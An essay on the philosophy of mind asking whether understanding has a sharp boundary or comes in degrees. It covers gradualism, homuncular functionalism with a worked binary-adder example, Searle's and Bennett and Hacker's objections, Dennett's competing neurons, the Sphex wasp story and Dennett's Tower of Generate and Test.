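# Whether intelligence and understanding have a sharp boundary or come in degrees

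## What a sharp boundary for minds would be

Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists disagree about whether a line separates systems that think and understand from systems that do not. On one view, every system falls on one side of such a line or the other. On another, called gradualism, minds arise from simpler abilities by small steps, and no single step turns a mindless system into one with a mind. The dispute covers animals, infants and machines. Language models are neural networks that engineers train to predict text, and usually train further to answer questions, reason or act. They have added new cases to the dispute because they now do many things that people used to take as signs of understanding.

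Nearly everyone will say that an adult understands something, and most people will say that a thermostat understands nothing, but people disagree about where between the two understanding begins. A thermostat switches the heating on when the room falls below a set temperature. A bacterium moves towards sugar by comparing the concentration around it now with that of a moment ago. A wasp digs a burrow, stocks it with paralysed prey and lays an egg there. A dog fetches its lead when it wants a walk. A toddler asks where rain comes from, and an adult can answer, notice that the answer is incomplete and look up the rest.

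These six systems are too far apart for an exact answer. A sharp boundary is a point in a series of very slightly different systems where one lacks a property and the next has it, so finding one requires filling the gaps between the six. Growth fills some of them, since every adult was once a toddler and, before that, a single cell. In *Borderline consciousness*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2023) writes that if there were a sharp boundary among animals, one species of toad might have just barely what it takes to be conscious while an almost identical species falls just short.

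Arranging the six in a row also assumes that they differ along one scale, and some of the positions below reject that assumption. The philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith (2025) warns in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution* that it is tempting to think of cognition as a single sequence, although evolution branches. Dogs did not descend from wasps, and the thermostat has no place on the evolutionary tree.

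### Three questions in one

People who ask whether minds have a sharp boundary may be asking about history, about the property itself or about a word.

The historical question is whether minds arose by small steps. Godfrey-Smith (2021), in *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience*, notes that complex new traits do not come into existence whole. If materialism is true (the view that everything, minds included, is physical), it seems to him that felt experience must also have arisen gradually. A second question is whether understanding itself appears all at once at some point along those steps, however slowly its causes built up. A third is whether the word "understands" has a precise extent, so that a competent speaker with all the facts could say of every system whether the word applies.

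The three questions can have different answers, as boiling water shows. Water in a pan on a steady flame warms gradually and changes little with most added degrees, but at about 100 °C it boils. So a gradual history does not by itself rule out a sudden change in the property. In *Consciousness and Evolution*, the philosopher Colin McGinn infers from gradualism that evolution must have passed through an intermediate, semi-conscious stage, though he wonders in passing whether the idea of a semi-conscious mind is a contradiction. If gradualism means only that the causes accumulated bit by bit, his inference also needs the premise that consciousness developed gradually along with them, rather than suddenly, as boiling does.

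Schwitzgebel points out that water does not freeze in an instant, and that a close enough look finds intermediate states. Boiling is similar, since a change can be abrupt at an everyday scale and gradual at the scale of molecules. The comparison gives some support to the claim that minds appear quickly, with many abilities arriving together, but much less to the claim that there is no in-between state at all, even for a moment.

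A property can have a sharp lower boundary and still come in degrees above it. A lamp on a dimmer switch, for example, is either on or off at any setting, even though its brightness varies. There is little doubt that understanding comes in degrees. According to *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (2026), a paper on the logic of the concept, philosophers widely accept this about understanding but typically do not treat knowledge the same way. Some people understand better than others why the Earth orbits the Sun, and a teacher who applies a stricter standard may stop crediting a student with understanding without implying that the student understands nothing. All of this could be true even if there were a least degree of understanding, with none below it.

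Unlike the water and the lamp, the word "bald" is vague, meaning that it has borderline cases and no evident cut-off. Varzi (2003), in *Vagueness*, gives Picasso as a clear case of a bald man and the Count of Monte Cristo as a clear case of a man who is not, and observes that our concept specifies no exact number of hairs between them. Some men in the middle are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. More research does not obviously help with such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on vagueness holds that no amount of measurement or analysis will settle whether a man 1.8 metres tall is tall. Vague words also give rise to the heap paradox, an argument that reaches an absurd conclusion by steps too small to seem to matter. Some philosophers reply that "bald" does have an exact cut-off but nobody can find it, a view that *Sorites Paradox*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of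 Philosophy, calls the epistemic theory.

Unlike the boiling point of water, a legal boundary can be sharp without marking any change in the thing it classifies. In many countries a person legally becomes an adult at midnight on their eighteenth birthday, though nothing in the person changes at that moment. A legislature could define "understands" just as precisely, for example by a test score, but that would not show whether understanding itself has a sharp boundary.

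Doubt about a case can also come from ignorance alone. Earthworms move purposefully and have rudimentary nervous systems, and it is hard to say whether they are conscious. A review of Michael Tye's *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises the question of whether consciousness itself is indeterminate in such creatures or we just cannot tell whether they have it. We would expect well-informed observers to disagree in either case, so their disagreement is weak evidence for both answers.

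### The main terms

Much of the argument depends on the difference between competence and comprehension. Competence is a reliable ability to do something well, whether or not the doer knows what it is doing or why. Comprehension, or understanding, is grasping what one is doing or why it works. Daniel Dennett illustrates the difference with arithmetic in *A Perfect and Beautiful Machine* (2012). "Computer" was once a job title, and the people who held the job had to understand mathematics. Alan Turing, who laid the foundations of computer science, saw that a machine could do the same work by following mechanical steps, without knowing what arithmetic is.

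It is harder to say what comprehension adds. Ludwig Wittgenstein described understanding as "seeing connections", and the philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig describes it as grasping the explanatory and conceptual links between pieces of information; *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats these as versions of one idea. A pupil who can explain how the date of an eclipse depends on the orbits of the Earth and the Moon has grasped some of these links, while one who has only memorised the date knows a single fact. Whether grasping links is more than having a large stock of competences (recalling, inferring, explaining, correcting oneself) is in dispute. If it is not, a system can presumably acquire comprehension piece by piece.

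Intelligence is a looser word. Tharin Pillay (2026), in *Why Experts Can’t Agree on Whether AI Has a Mind*, describes intelligent behaviour as using some ingenuity to reach specific goals. This covers what a system achieves but leaves open whether the system understands what it is doing.

Intentionality, in the technical sense, is the property of being about something, as a belief can be about the weather or a hope about next week. It has little to do with intending. Understanding seems to require it, since whoever understands must understand something. The metal strip in an old thermostat is a puzzling case. It bends as the room cools, so its shape carries information about temperature, but it is far from obvious that its state is about temperature in the way that a person's thought "it's cold in here" is.

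Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, not what it is made of. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* illustrates this by comparing mousetraps with diamonds. Anything that can catch or kill mice is a mousetrap, whether it works by spring, glue or poison. A diamond has to be carbon with a particular crystal structure, so even a perfect imitation in another material is not a diamond. Functionalists think minds are like mousetraps, so they see no obstacle in principle to a mind made from silicon. René Descartes thought minds consist of a special thinking substance, which would make them more like diamonds. Functionalism does not settle whether minds have a sharp boundary, because some functions come in degrees, such as catching mice, and others seem all-or-nothing, such as opening a particular lock.

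A creature or state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature or to be in that state. Schwitzgebel defines the term by example. The mild pain you feel when you pinch the back of your hand is conscious in this sense. The processes that keep you balanced as you walk are not, nor are the many facts you know but are not now recalling. Consciousness and understanding may be separable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers accept a functionalist account of beliefs and other states with intentionality but reject it for sensations. On their view, a machine could in principle understand a sentence and feel nothing, and one of the two properties could have a sharp boundary while the other had none.

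### Four positions

The oldest position is that there is one line. Descartes held it in the form just described, since a thing presumably either has a thinking substance or lacks one. Its best-known modern defender in the case of machines is the American philosopher John Searle. In the test that Turing proposed, a machine counts as intelligent if a person conversing with it by text cannot reliably tell it from another human being. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* summarises Searle's view as being that a system may pass this test and lack any genuine understanding of the language it uses. Searle accepts that understanding has degrees. In his original 1980 article, he allowed that he understood German only partly, and he put the computer's understanding at zero. On this view, understanding is like the dimmable lamp in that it varies in degree once it is present, and a defender has to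 explain what makes it present at all.

Others see a smooth continuum. The biologist Michael Levin places mind and intelligence on a spectrum that includes single cells and simple algorithms. Godfrey-Smith, in an interview with Pillay, also sees no sharp boundary. He says that if having a mind means being clearly distinct from one's surroundings and having some capacity to process information, a single-celled organism would qualify and a plant probably would not, but that these properties emerge gradually. Defenders of a continuum do not need to find a special ingredient that all minds share, but they do have to explain what the scale measures and why its lowest reaches should be called mind when plainer words such as "regulation" or "response" would do.

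Another view rejects both a single boundary and a smooth continuum. Aaron Sloman, a philosopher who worked on artificial intelligence, argued in a 1984 paper that the space of possible minds contains many discontinuities. Big Think quotes the paper as concluding that "the space is not a continuum, nor is it a dichotomy". On this view, no single discontinuity separates minds from everything else, and a system may be past some of them and short of others. For example, a traditional chess program can search many moves ahead but cannot recognise a chessboard in a photograph. A dog cannot plan a chess move, though it recognises its owner at a distance. Listing what each can do would then be more useful than asking which of them has a mind.

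The remaining position is that there is no fact about whether a system understands beyond how useful it is to interpret it that way. It draws on Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Someone playing a chess computer does this by assuming that it wants to win and knows how the pieces move. The stance also works for a thermostat but adds little, because a description of the switch predicts its behavior just as well. John McCarthy's draft *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1976) examines the same practice of crediting machines with beliefs, intentions and wants. If understanding is only a matter of useful interpretation, it is a mistake to look for a boundary in the system itself.

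Dennett holds this view only approximately, since he maintained that the patterns visible from the intentional stance are real. Even an interpretation adopted for its usefulness is constrained by what it interprets. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett treats how definite a thought we may credit to an animal as a matter of detail, to be settled by clarifying the concepts and then studying the animal's behaviour.

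A philosopher can hold different positions about different properties. For example, one might think that consciousness is either present or absent, that intelligence is a continuum, and that talk of a thermostat's beliefs is a convenient way of speaking.

### Why the answer matters

People who must judge whether an animal or a machine is intelligent or understands will look for different things depending on which position they accept. If there is one sharp line, they must identify the decisive feature and check for it. A system without that feature does not qualify, however well it performs. If there is a continuum, they must measure where the system falls on it. If there are many discontinuities, they need a profile of separate abilities and should expect it to be uneven. On the interpretive view, they must test whether treating the system as one that understands predicts what it will do,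 including in untested situations.

The same observation can therefore support different conclusions. Suppose a hospital tries out a language model that explains drug interactions well and then makes an elementary mistake about a dose. A doctor who believes in a sharp boundary may take the mistake as a sign that the model never understood drug interactions at all. A colleague who thinks understanding comes in degrees takes it as a limit to what the model understands. The two may agree about every output and still disagree about which patients the model should be used for. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes much of the present debate in similar terms, as a choice between genuine understanding and the mere appearance of it produced by pattern-matching and recombining fragments of memorised text. It argues that responsible deployment and governance depend on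 knowing what these systems can grasp.

What we owe animals, and perhaps machines, may depend more on whether they can feel than on whether they understand, which is a practical reason to distinguish feeling from understanding. Pillay reports that more people than ever are treating AI systems as if they were conscious, and notes that if these people are right, there are hard questions about the systems' moral and legal status.

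Better evidence will not end every disagreement about whether AI systems understand. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that these disputes often come less from conflicting data than from different assumptions about what understanding requires. Two people who use different criteria without saying so can study the same results for years and still disagree. But the paper also holds that clarifying the concepts cannot alone determine whether a given system understands, which also requires examining the system.

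## Breaking an intelligent task into parts that need no intelligence

Suppose someone explains how you see a tree by saying that light forms an image at the back of your eye, nerves carry the image into your brain, and something in there looks at it. This explains very little, because whatever looks at the image must itself be able to see. If it sees because a second onlooker inside it looks at a second image, that onlooker will need a third, and so on without end. Similarly, if I chose the soup because an inner agent weighed it against the salad, we still need to know how the agent weighed them. Philosophers call such an agent a homunculus, Latin for "little man", and traditionally considered any theory that relied on one fatally flawed.

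If the objection held against every theory with inner agents, gradualism would be hard to defend, because every explanation of intelligence would have to mention something already intelligent. It would then be unclear how anyone could build intelligence from simpler abilities.

### Why the regress can stop

In 1961, the psychologist Fred Attneave defended homunculi by pointing out that the regress begins only if the inner agent has to do everything the person does. If some of the work happens outside the inner agent, that agent has less to do than the person, and the theory has made progress.

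Fodor (1968), in *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation*, gave a deliberately silly example in which a little man in your head keeps a library. When you want to tie your shoes, he fetches the volume on shoe-tying, reads that he should take the left end of the lace in the left hand, and presses a button with that label. Wheels and levers move the hand. Fodor then added a foreman for grasping shoelaces, whose workers have jobs such as searching the input for traces of shoelace.

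Fodor denied that this dodged the question. He argued that the instructions supply the explanation, and that the little man temporarily stands in for whatever mechanisms apply them, though he admitted that no psychologist could yet specify those mechanisms. The blog Conscious Entities (2013) suggests calling such stand-ins "black boxes", since a homunculus in the usual sense has the full range of human abilities.

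Daniel Dennett made a general method of this in *Brainstorms* (1978). He took it from the way programmers then designed artificial intelligence, as Dennett (2008), in *Competition in the brain*, recalls. The philosopher William Lycan developed it further in the 1980s and called it homuncular functionalism, the name that Gessell and De Brigard (2018), in *The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science*, also use. It goes as follows:

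1. Describe what the whole system does in the words we use for people. A programmer might want a computer that understands questions in English.
2. Divide the job among a team of agents with narrower tasks. Dennett's examples are evaluators, rememberers, discriminators and overseers.
3. Replace each agent with a team of its own, whose members are less clever than the agent they replace.
4. Repeat this until the agents have only jobs such as picking the larger of two numbers when told to. A machine can do that, so no agent remains to be explained.
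5. The chain therefore has a last link. The regress is finite, and the finished explanation contains no intelligence that it has not accounted for.

The argument depends mostly on the requirement that each new team be less clever than the agent it replaces, since an equally clever replacement would bring back the original problem. The decreases in cleverness also must not keep shrinking, because a number that is repeatedly halved never reaches zero. In a computer, engineers know that the chain ends because they built the bottom level themselves. For the brain, the claim that the chain ends was a bet on future research, though a reasonable one, since a brain has a finite number of cells.

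Alan Turing had already suggested a similar picture in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), where he compared the mind to an onion. When we can explain a mental operation mechanically, we say that it is only a skin that we must strip off to find the real mind. Underneath we find another skin, and so on. Either we eventually reach the real mind, or we reach a skin with nothing in it, in which case the whole mind is mechanical. Turing did not claim that this was a proof, and he described the onion and a neighbouring analogy as "recitations tending to produce belief". The analogy doesn't favour either outcome, so someone who believes in a sharp boundary can expect to find a core. Dennett's method adds a reason to expect none, because it gives a procedure for taking apart whatever remains.

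### A circuit that adds

An adding circuit is small enough to take apart completely. Computers write numbers in binary, where the columns stand for ones, twos, fours and eights instead of ones, tens and hundreds. Six is 0110 (a four and a two) and seven is 0111 (a four, a two and a one). Given these two numbers, the circuit should produce thirteen, which is 1101.

At the top level, one component adds two four-digit binary numbers. One level down, four one-bit adders handle one column each. Each adds a digit from each number and a carry from the column to its right, for a total of at most three, then outputs one digit and passes a carry to the left.

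| Column | Digit of 6 | Digit of 7 | Carry in | Total | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Twos | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Fours | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Eights | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The written digits, from the eights down to the ones, are 1101.

Each one-bit adder consists of five logic gates, which are small circuits with two inputs and one output. An AND gate gives 1 if both inputs are 1. An OR gate gives 1 if at least one input is 1. An XOR gate gives 1 if the two inputs differ. One XOR gate compares the two digits, and another compares that result with the carry from the right to produce the digit to write. One AND gate detects whether both digits are 1, and another detects whether the first XOR gate's result and the incoming carry are both 1. If either AND gate gives 1, the OR gate sends a carry to the left.

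| Column | First XOR | Second XOR (digit written) | First AND | Second AND | OR (carry out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Twos | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fours | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Eights | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gates are made only of switches. A lamp on a wire with two switches in a row lights only when both are closed, and an AND gate can work the same way.

None of the twenty gates can add on its own. An XOR gate comes closest, since it gives the right answer for 0 + 0, 0 + 1 and 1 + 0, but it gives 0 for 1 + 1. Together, an XOR gate and an AND gate get all four sums right, with the XOR gate supplying the digit and the AND gate the carry. So a whole can have an ability that none of its parts has. The fact that no neuron or transistor understands anything therefore doesn't prove that a brain or a computer can't.

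The circuit's ability to add also comes in degrees. If someone cuts the wire that carries from the twos to the fours, the circuit gives 9 for 6 + 7. But it still gets 160 of the 256 possible sums right, because those sums need no carry at that point. An engineer would call the circuit broken, but it would be odd to insist that it does not add at all.

Lycan argued from cases like this in *Consciousness* (1987) that nature does not have just two levels, one of functions and one of the physical structure that carries them out. Someone designing the adder treats a gate as a piece of structure, while someone designing the gate treats it as a function that switches have to perform. If the same holds in the brain, there is no particular level at which the mental description stops and the mechanical one begins.

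But the circuit does not understand addition. It cannot use a sum to work out how many chairs a room needs, or explain why 6 + 7 must be one more than 6 + 6. If a gate fails, it keeps producing wrong answers without detecting the error. It has competence without comprehension, and the example does not show whether adding more circuits like it would ever produce comprehension.

Dennett would answer that applying sums, explaining them and catching errors are further tasks, which other teams can do. A sceptic will reply that this only adds competences. The adder example cannot settle the dispute, because addition has an exact definition. We can list the right output for every pair of inputs and check the circuit against the list. Nobody has such a list for understanding, so the difficulty arises in describing the whole task, before we divide it into parts.

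### Searle's objection to the bottom level

John Searle thought the method never eliminates the last homunculus. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he imagines a computer that multiplies six by eight. The agent at the top can multiply, the stupider one below it can only add, those below that can only convert numbers into binary, and those at the bottom can only say "zero one". Searle argues that a voltage in the circuit counts as a 1 only because somebody treats it as one. That person is outside the chain of agents, and no one has replaced him with a machine. This is not a problem for an ordinary computer, whose user does the interpreting, but it is a problem for a brain, which has no user.

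The adder partly supports Searle's objection, which is separate from his better-known Chinese room argument. Engineers usually call a high voltage 1 and a low voltage 0. If we read the same voltages the other way round, the inputs become 1001 and 1000, or 9 and 8, and the output, including the last carry, becomes 10010, or 18. On this reversed reading, the circuit always adds the two numbers and then adds one more. Nothing physical has changed, and the voltages alone do not determine which of the two sums the circuit is doing.

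Searle also claims that on the textbook definition of computation the wall behind him is running a word processor, since some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same structure as the program. This is much less convincing, because one can find such a pattern in a wall only by choosing it to fit, whereas the adder gives the right output for all 256 pairs of inputs, including pairs that nobody has tried. Searle accepts that a stricter definition, requiring the right causal relations between states, could probably exclude the wall. But he thinks the deeper problem would remain, because someone would still have to interpret the states.

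A defender of Dennett can reply that the agents at the bottom never had to read anything. An AND gate puts out a high voltage when both its inputs are high. That describes its whole job without mentioning digits, so a machine can replace the last homunculus. Only a person who wants to call the result "thirteen" needs an interpretation. Searle himself notes that we define carburettors and thermostats by their physical effects, which limits what they can be made of. We could define the parts of a brain in the same way, by the effects each has on the next and finally on the muscles.

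Searle would answer that this is neurobiology and no longer computation. He holds that a formal pattern has no causal powers beyond those of the material it occurs in, so citing the pattern does not explain how the brain works. This is a serious objection to the view that a mind simply is a program. It is a weaker objection to homuncular functionalism, which needs only a chain of simpler and simpler jobs that ends in physics, and as far as behaviour goes, the chain does end there.

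The remaining part of the objection concerns intentionality. The top of the chain is about something (numbers, shoelaces, questions in English), and the voltages at the bottom do not determine what that is. An animal may leave less room for interpretation than a bare circuit. When certain cells in a frog's eye respond to small moving things and the frog's tongue then shoots out, the cells' activity seems better interpreted as being about flies than about numbers, whether or not anyone is watching. Philosophers disagree about whether such links are enough to make a state about flies.

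### Whether parts can decide or remember

The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker object to assigning mental tasks to parts in the first place. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), they argue that words such as "sees", "decides" and "remembers" apply to whole people and animals, not to brains or parts of brains. They call this mistake the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. Anthony Kenny made a similar complaint in 1971.

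Bennett and Hacker start from how we use the words. Wittgenstein remarked that we can say only of a living human being, or of something that behaves like one, that it sees or is blind. We judge that a woman is deciding because she hesitates, asks for advice and changes her mind, but a patch of cortex does none of these things. They conclude that the sentence "this region decides" has no clear sense, so it is not even false, and no experiment could support it. If they are right, the method fails as soon as it introduces its discriminators and rememberers.

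Dennett answered them at a debate in 2005. He agreed that it would be a fallacy to credit part of a brain with belief in the full sense, and pointed out that he had distinguished persons from their parts in 1969. He attributes to the parts a reduced kind of belief, which lacks many of the word's everyday implications. The value of doing this depends on whether it helps scientists predict and explain.

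It is fair to ask what a reduced belief is, and for the adder there is a good answer. "This gate checks whether both digits are 1" means that its output is high exactly when both inputs are high, so we can drop the word "checks" without losing anything. Such words are harmless wherever a translation like this is available. For a brain region that "recognises faces" or "evaluates options", there is often no full translation yet. Bennett and Hacker's warning is useful in these cases, because a familiar verb can make it seem that something has been explained when it hasn't.

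Their stronger claim, that such sentences make no sense, is harder to accept. A plane flies and its engines do not, but both are made of metal, so we have to consider for each word whether it can apply to a part as well as the whole. Usage also changes. When "computer" was a job title, saying that a metal box could compute might have sounded like a misuse of language too.

But Dennett assumes in this reply that belief can come in reduced kinds, which is part of what gradualists need to show. Someone who thinks that deciding is all or nothing can accept every step of the method and still hold that the agents in the middle do not decide, just as no single logic gate adds numbers. The finite regress shows that a mind could consist of mindless parts, but it does not show that the agents in between have a little bit of mind.

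### Neurons as competing agents

Dennett later came to think he had been wrong about the lower levels. He said so in 2008 and at greater length in a 2013 talk for the website Edge. In *Brainstorms* he had pictured a committee with clear lines of reporting and, at the bottom, neurons that did little more than switch on and off. In *The Normal Well-Tempered Mind*, he still maintains that the brain is a computer, though one very unlike a laptop, but he gives up the tidy hierarchy. io9's *Is it time to move past the idea that our brain is like a computer?* quotes him comparing the brain to "anarchy with some elements of democracy".

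Dennett's reason is that neurons have needs. In a computer, every circuit gets electricity whether or not it does anything useful, and processes wait their turn in a queue. But he thinks a neuron has to compete for energy and raw materials, and that the winners are those that connect well and gain influence in their networks. A neuron without work gets fewer neuromodulators, the chemicals that adjust how neurons respond. It then begins to lose its receptors for them and eventually dies.

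This would explain why idle neurons readily take on new functions. When the neuroscientist Michael Merzenich stitched two of a monkey's fingers together, the areas of cortex that had represented them separately shrank, which freed tissue for other uses. The areas grew back after he removed the stitches. If people wear a blindfold for long enough, their visual cortex starts to respond to touch. Dennett does not think neurons are conscious, and says that if they were, the fungus that causes athlete's foot would be too.

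In Edge's *Intuition Pumps* he had already praised designs in which many small "demons" start projects of their own, tear them apart and compete to reach the final. His new claim was that single neurons compete too. He also speculated that a genetic change has made neurons slightly feral, and so revived some habits of their free-living ancestors.

Conscious Entities rejects this speculation, arguing that neurons depend too heavily on the supporting cells around them to act independently, and that they probably evolved from cells that were already specialised. It also argues that Dennett confuses what a neuron does to stay alive with what it does as a signalling device. This objection also bears on the milder claim about competition, because Dennett needs evidence that the struggle to stay alive shapes the signals. The cases of reorganisation are suggestive but could have other causes.

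The revision adds one level to the regress, but the regress still ends in parts that need no intelligence. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), which Gessell and De Brigard discuss, Dennett moves the mindless bottom level inside the neuron, to motor proteins and microtubules, which a machine could replace.

The requirement that each team do a share of its predecessor's job is harder to defend. A neuron that competes to stay alive is not obviously doing a small piece of remembering. Gessell and De Brigard suggest that psychologists who start from memory will divide it into encoders and retrievers, while neuroscientists who start from neurons may find a network that predicts some property that belongs to no analysis of memory. The two hierarchies might then never meet. Their example is hypothetical, and they report no actual mismatch. Dennett could also reply that self-interest and teamwork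 often coincide. An accountant who works only for her salary still does the accounts, and Dennett himself says that neurons remain good team players.

Even so, the revision makes it less plausible that intelligence decreases evenly from one level to the next. The parts of a person become simpler and less intelligent at each lower level until we reach cells, which we may again have to describe as wanting things. Gessell and De Brigard add that neurons influence one another in ways that switches don't, for example by releasing transmitter into the space around them and so affecting a whole circuit at once.

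The revision also gives a new reason to doubt that doing the same tasks is enough for having the same kind of mind. Dennett suspects that people who feel a computer could never care about anything have dimly noticed that none of its parts has anything at stake. He attributes this to how computers are organised, and sees no reason why silicon would be less suited to caring than organic molecules. A computer whose parts had to compete for power might therefore be different. But according to Gessell and De Brigard, he has also held since at least 2003 that in practice probably no other material can do what neurons do.

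In an orderly committee, the overseers keep the whole coherent, so its coherence needs no separate explanation. If neurons compete instead, someone has to explain how the contest produces grammatical sentences and a stable character, and Conscious Entities finds no account of this in Dennett's work. Dennett did recognise the problem. When Edge asked its contributors for their "last question", he asked how trillions of selfish, short-sighted cells could come to form a person who can love and keep a promise.

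## Competence without comprehension, and four kinds of creature

Dennett thinks capable things usually come from parts and processes that understand nothing. A person can keep a promise, for example, even though none of their cells knows what a promise is. Turing's machine, which calculates without knowing what arithmetic is, was one case of competence without comprehension. Dennett thinks Darwin had already found another, because natural selection produces good designs without understanding them.

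Before Darwin, most people assumed that a well-made thing needs a maker cleverer than itself. Robert Beverly MacKenzie, a Victorian critic, complained that Darwin's theory put "Absolute Ignorance" in the place of a wise creator. Dennett accepts that description but doesn't share the objection. Organisms vary, some variants leave more offspring, and the offspring resemble their parents. Over enough generations, this process produced eyes and wings, and no step required any knowledge of optics or flight.

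Clerks did the calculating in Turing's day, and he reached his result by working out how little each step required of them. A clerk must be able to tell 99999999999 from 9999999999, which is hard at a glance, but anyone can cross off the digits in pairs, one from each number, and see which runs out first. Turing assumed that a clerk takes in only a limited number of symbols at a time, and that the next action depends only on those symbols and the clerk's current state of mind. A machine can follow rules of that kind.

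Turing's machine still has a designer who understands it, but Darwin's theory does without one. Dennett needs both results because he holds that a mindless process built minds out of mindless parts. The physicist Roger Penrose, whom he quotes, believes in natural selection but doubts that it could produce algorithms able to judge whether other algorithms are valid. Dennett replies that selection can do this in stages, by producing creatures whose learning repeats the cycle of trial and selection much faster.

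### Reasons that nobody has in mind

A termite mound has passages that let stale air escape, and the colony might suffocate without them. That is a good reason to build them, but no termite knows it. Each worker responds to what is close by, such as damp mud that another worker has just put down, and no plan of the mound exists anywhere in the colony. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, Dennett compares a termite mound with the Sagrada Família, a similar-looking church in Barcelona. Its architect, Antoni Gaudí, had drawings of the towers and could defend the design before construction began.

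Dennett calls reasons like the termites' "free-floating rationales" or, in a phrase quoted in a Public Discourse review, "reasons without reasoners". He means that the reason explains why the trait exists, and that this was true long before any biologist said so. Colonies with badly ventilated mounds did worse, so today's termites descend from those that built better ones.

Dennett (1996) gives another case in *Kinds of Minds*. The writer Elizabeth Marshall Thomas claimed that many dog mothers refuse to mate with their sons for reasons that dogs know and we do not. Dennett does not question the refusal, but he asks why we should suppose that dogs have more insight into their instincts than we have into ours. Inbreeding harms offspring, which is enough to explain how the aversion evolved, whether or not any dog has thought about it.

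These are causes, but calling them reasons is more than a manner of speaking, because the history of selection gives us a standard by which an air passage can succeed or fail. A blocked passage fails to do what it is there for. A landslide also has causes, but no such standard applies to it.

Jerry Fodor, who reviewed Dennett's earlier book *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, thought this standard was too loose to support talk of reasons. If every small dark speck near a pond is a fly, a frog that snaps at flies and a frog that snaps at specks will eat the same meals and leave equally many offspring. A breeder could say which frog he wanted, but natural selection has no mind with which to distinguish them. Dennett answers that a free-floating reason is only as precise as the selection behind it. That seems acceptable for termites, since little depends on whether the passages are there to let carbon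 dioxide out or oxygen in. It is harder to accept for human thought, because a person can want a fly and not a speck, and Dennett has to explain where the extra precision comes from.

### The wasp and the cricket

For decades, the standard example of competence without comprehension was a digger wasp called *Sphex*, which the engineer Dean Wooldridge described in 1963. The wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, inspects the burrow, then comes out and drags the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. Wooldridge wrote that on one occasion this happened forty times. Dennett retold the story in several books, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but turns out to be mechanical.

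In *The Sphex story*, the philosopher Keijzer (2013) traced the anecdote to its source and found that the results had been mixed from the beginning. The French naturalist Henri Fabre reported in 1879 that one wasp repeated the routine forty times, but that wasps in another colony of the same species pulled the cricket straight in after a few attempts. George and Elizabeth Peckham tested an American wasp on three days, and each time she broke her routine after at most seven repeats. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result, although the book from which he probably took the story mentions it in the same paragraph.

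In 1985, Jane Brockmann published the most systematic test that Keijzer describes. She moved the prey of 31 wasps to as many as fifteen different places around the burrow. Twelve wasps repeated the inspection all fifteen times. Ten dragged the prey in from one of the new places, five gave up looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons. When she retested fourteen wasps, four stayed in the loop and five broke out.

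Repeating the inspection may also be less stupid than it looks. Brockmann thought it was almost certainly useful, because prey can get stuck in the burrow. Walter Teschner found that some related wasps use the visit to turn round, so that they can come out head first and grab the prey. Another digger wasp, which looks after several nests at once, inspects each one before hunting and adjusts the number of caterpillars she brings to what she found there. This effect lasts into the next day.

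Keijzer suspects that the story survives partly because both sides of an old dispute about the human mind can use it. If insects are mere mechanisms, people who think the human mind is not physical can say that we differ from them, and materialists can say that we are mechanisms too.

The correction only slightly weakens Dennett's general claim. A wasp that drags the cricket in on the fifth attempt need not understand burrows any better than one that never does, because her urge to inspect may have worn off. But the correction shows that the loop is a bad test of comprehension. If it were a good one, ten of Brockmann's wasps would have understood what they were doing and twelve of their neighbours would not.

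### Four methods of search

In *Kinds of Minds*, Dennett arranges creatures in what he calls the Tower of Generate and Test. Every creature in it finds good behaviour by generating candidates and discarding the bad ones, but the testing happens in a different place on each floor. He admits the scheme is greatly oversimplified.

Darwinian creatures are the most basic of the four kinds. Their behaviour is inborn and varies between individuals, and those with bad variants die. Skinnerian creatures, which Dennett names after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try out actions during their lives and repeat the ones that bring a reward. They must be born finding the right things rewarding, because a creature with these reactions reversed would seek out harm and soon die.

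Popperian creatures can reject a bad action before performing it. The philosopher Karl Popper said this lets our hypotheses die in our place. The creature needs information about the world in a form that can guide its choices, but it doesn't need a miniature copy of the world. Dennett compares a flight simulator with a book that describes every emergency a pilot may meet. The simulator probably teaches better, but a pilot can learn from either without crashing.

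Gregorian creatures also use tools that others have worked out. They are named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, who pointed out that a pair of scissors is a product of intelligence and also makes its user more intelligent. Gregory counted words among the most important tools. Someone who knows the word "poisonous" can avoid a mushroom that neither she nor anyone she has met has ever eaten.

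Dennett thinks that mammals, birds, reptiles, fish and even many invertebrates are Popperian. Part of his evidence comes from experiments in which rats explored a maze that contained no food. When experimenters later put food in the maze, these rats found the food faster than rats that had never seen the maze. They had learned the layout without being rewarded.

Godfrey-Smith objects that Dennett's definition of a Popperian creature is too broad, because it counts any creature that uses information from its surroundings to narrow its options before acting. Pavlov's dogs, which learned that a bell meant food, would qualify. For Godfrey-Smith, a Popperian creature must work out in its head what an action would lead to. Humans can do this, and some other mammals and birds may be able to.

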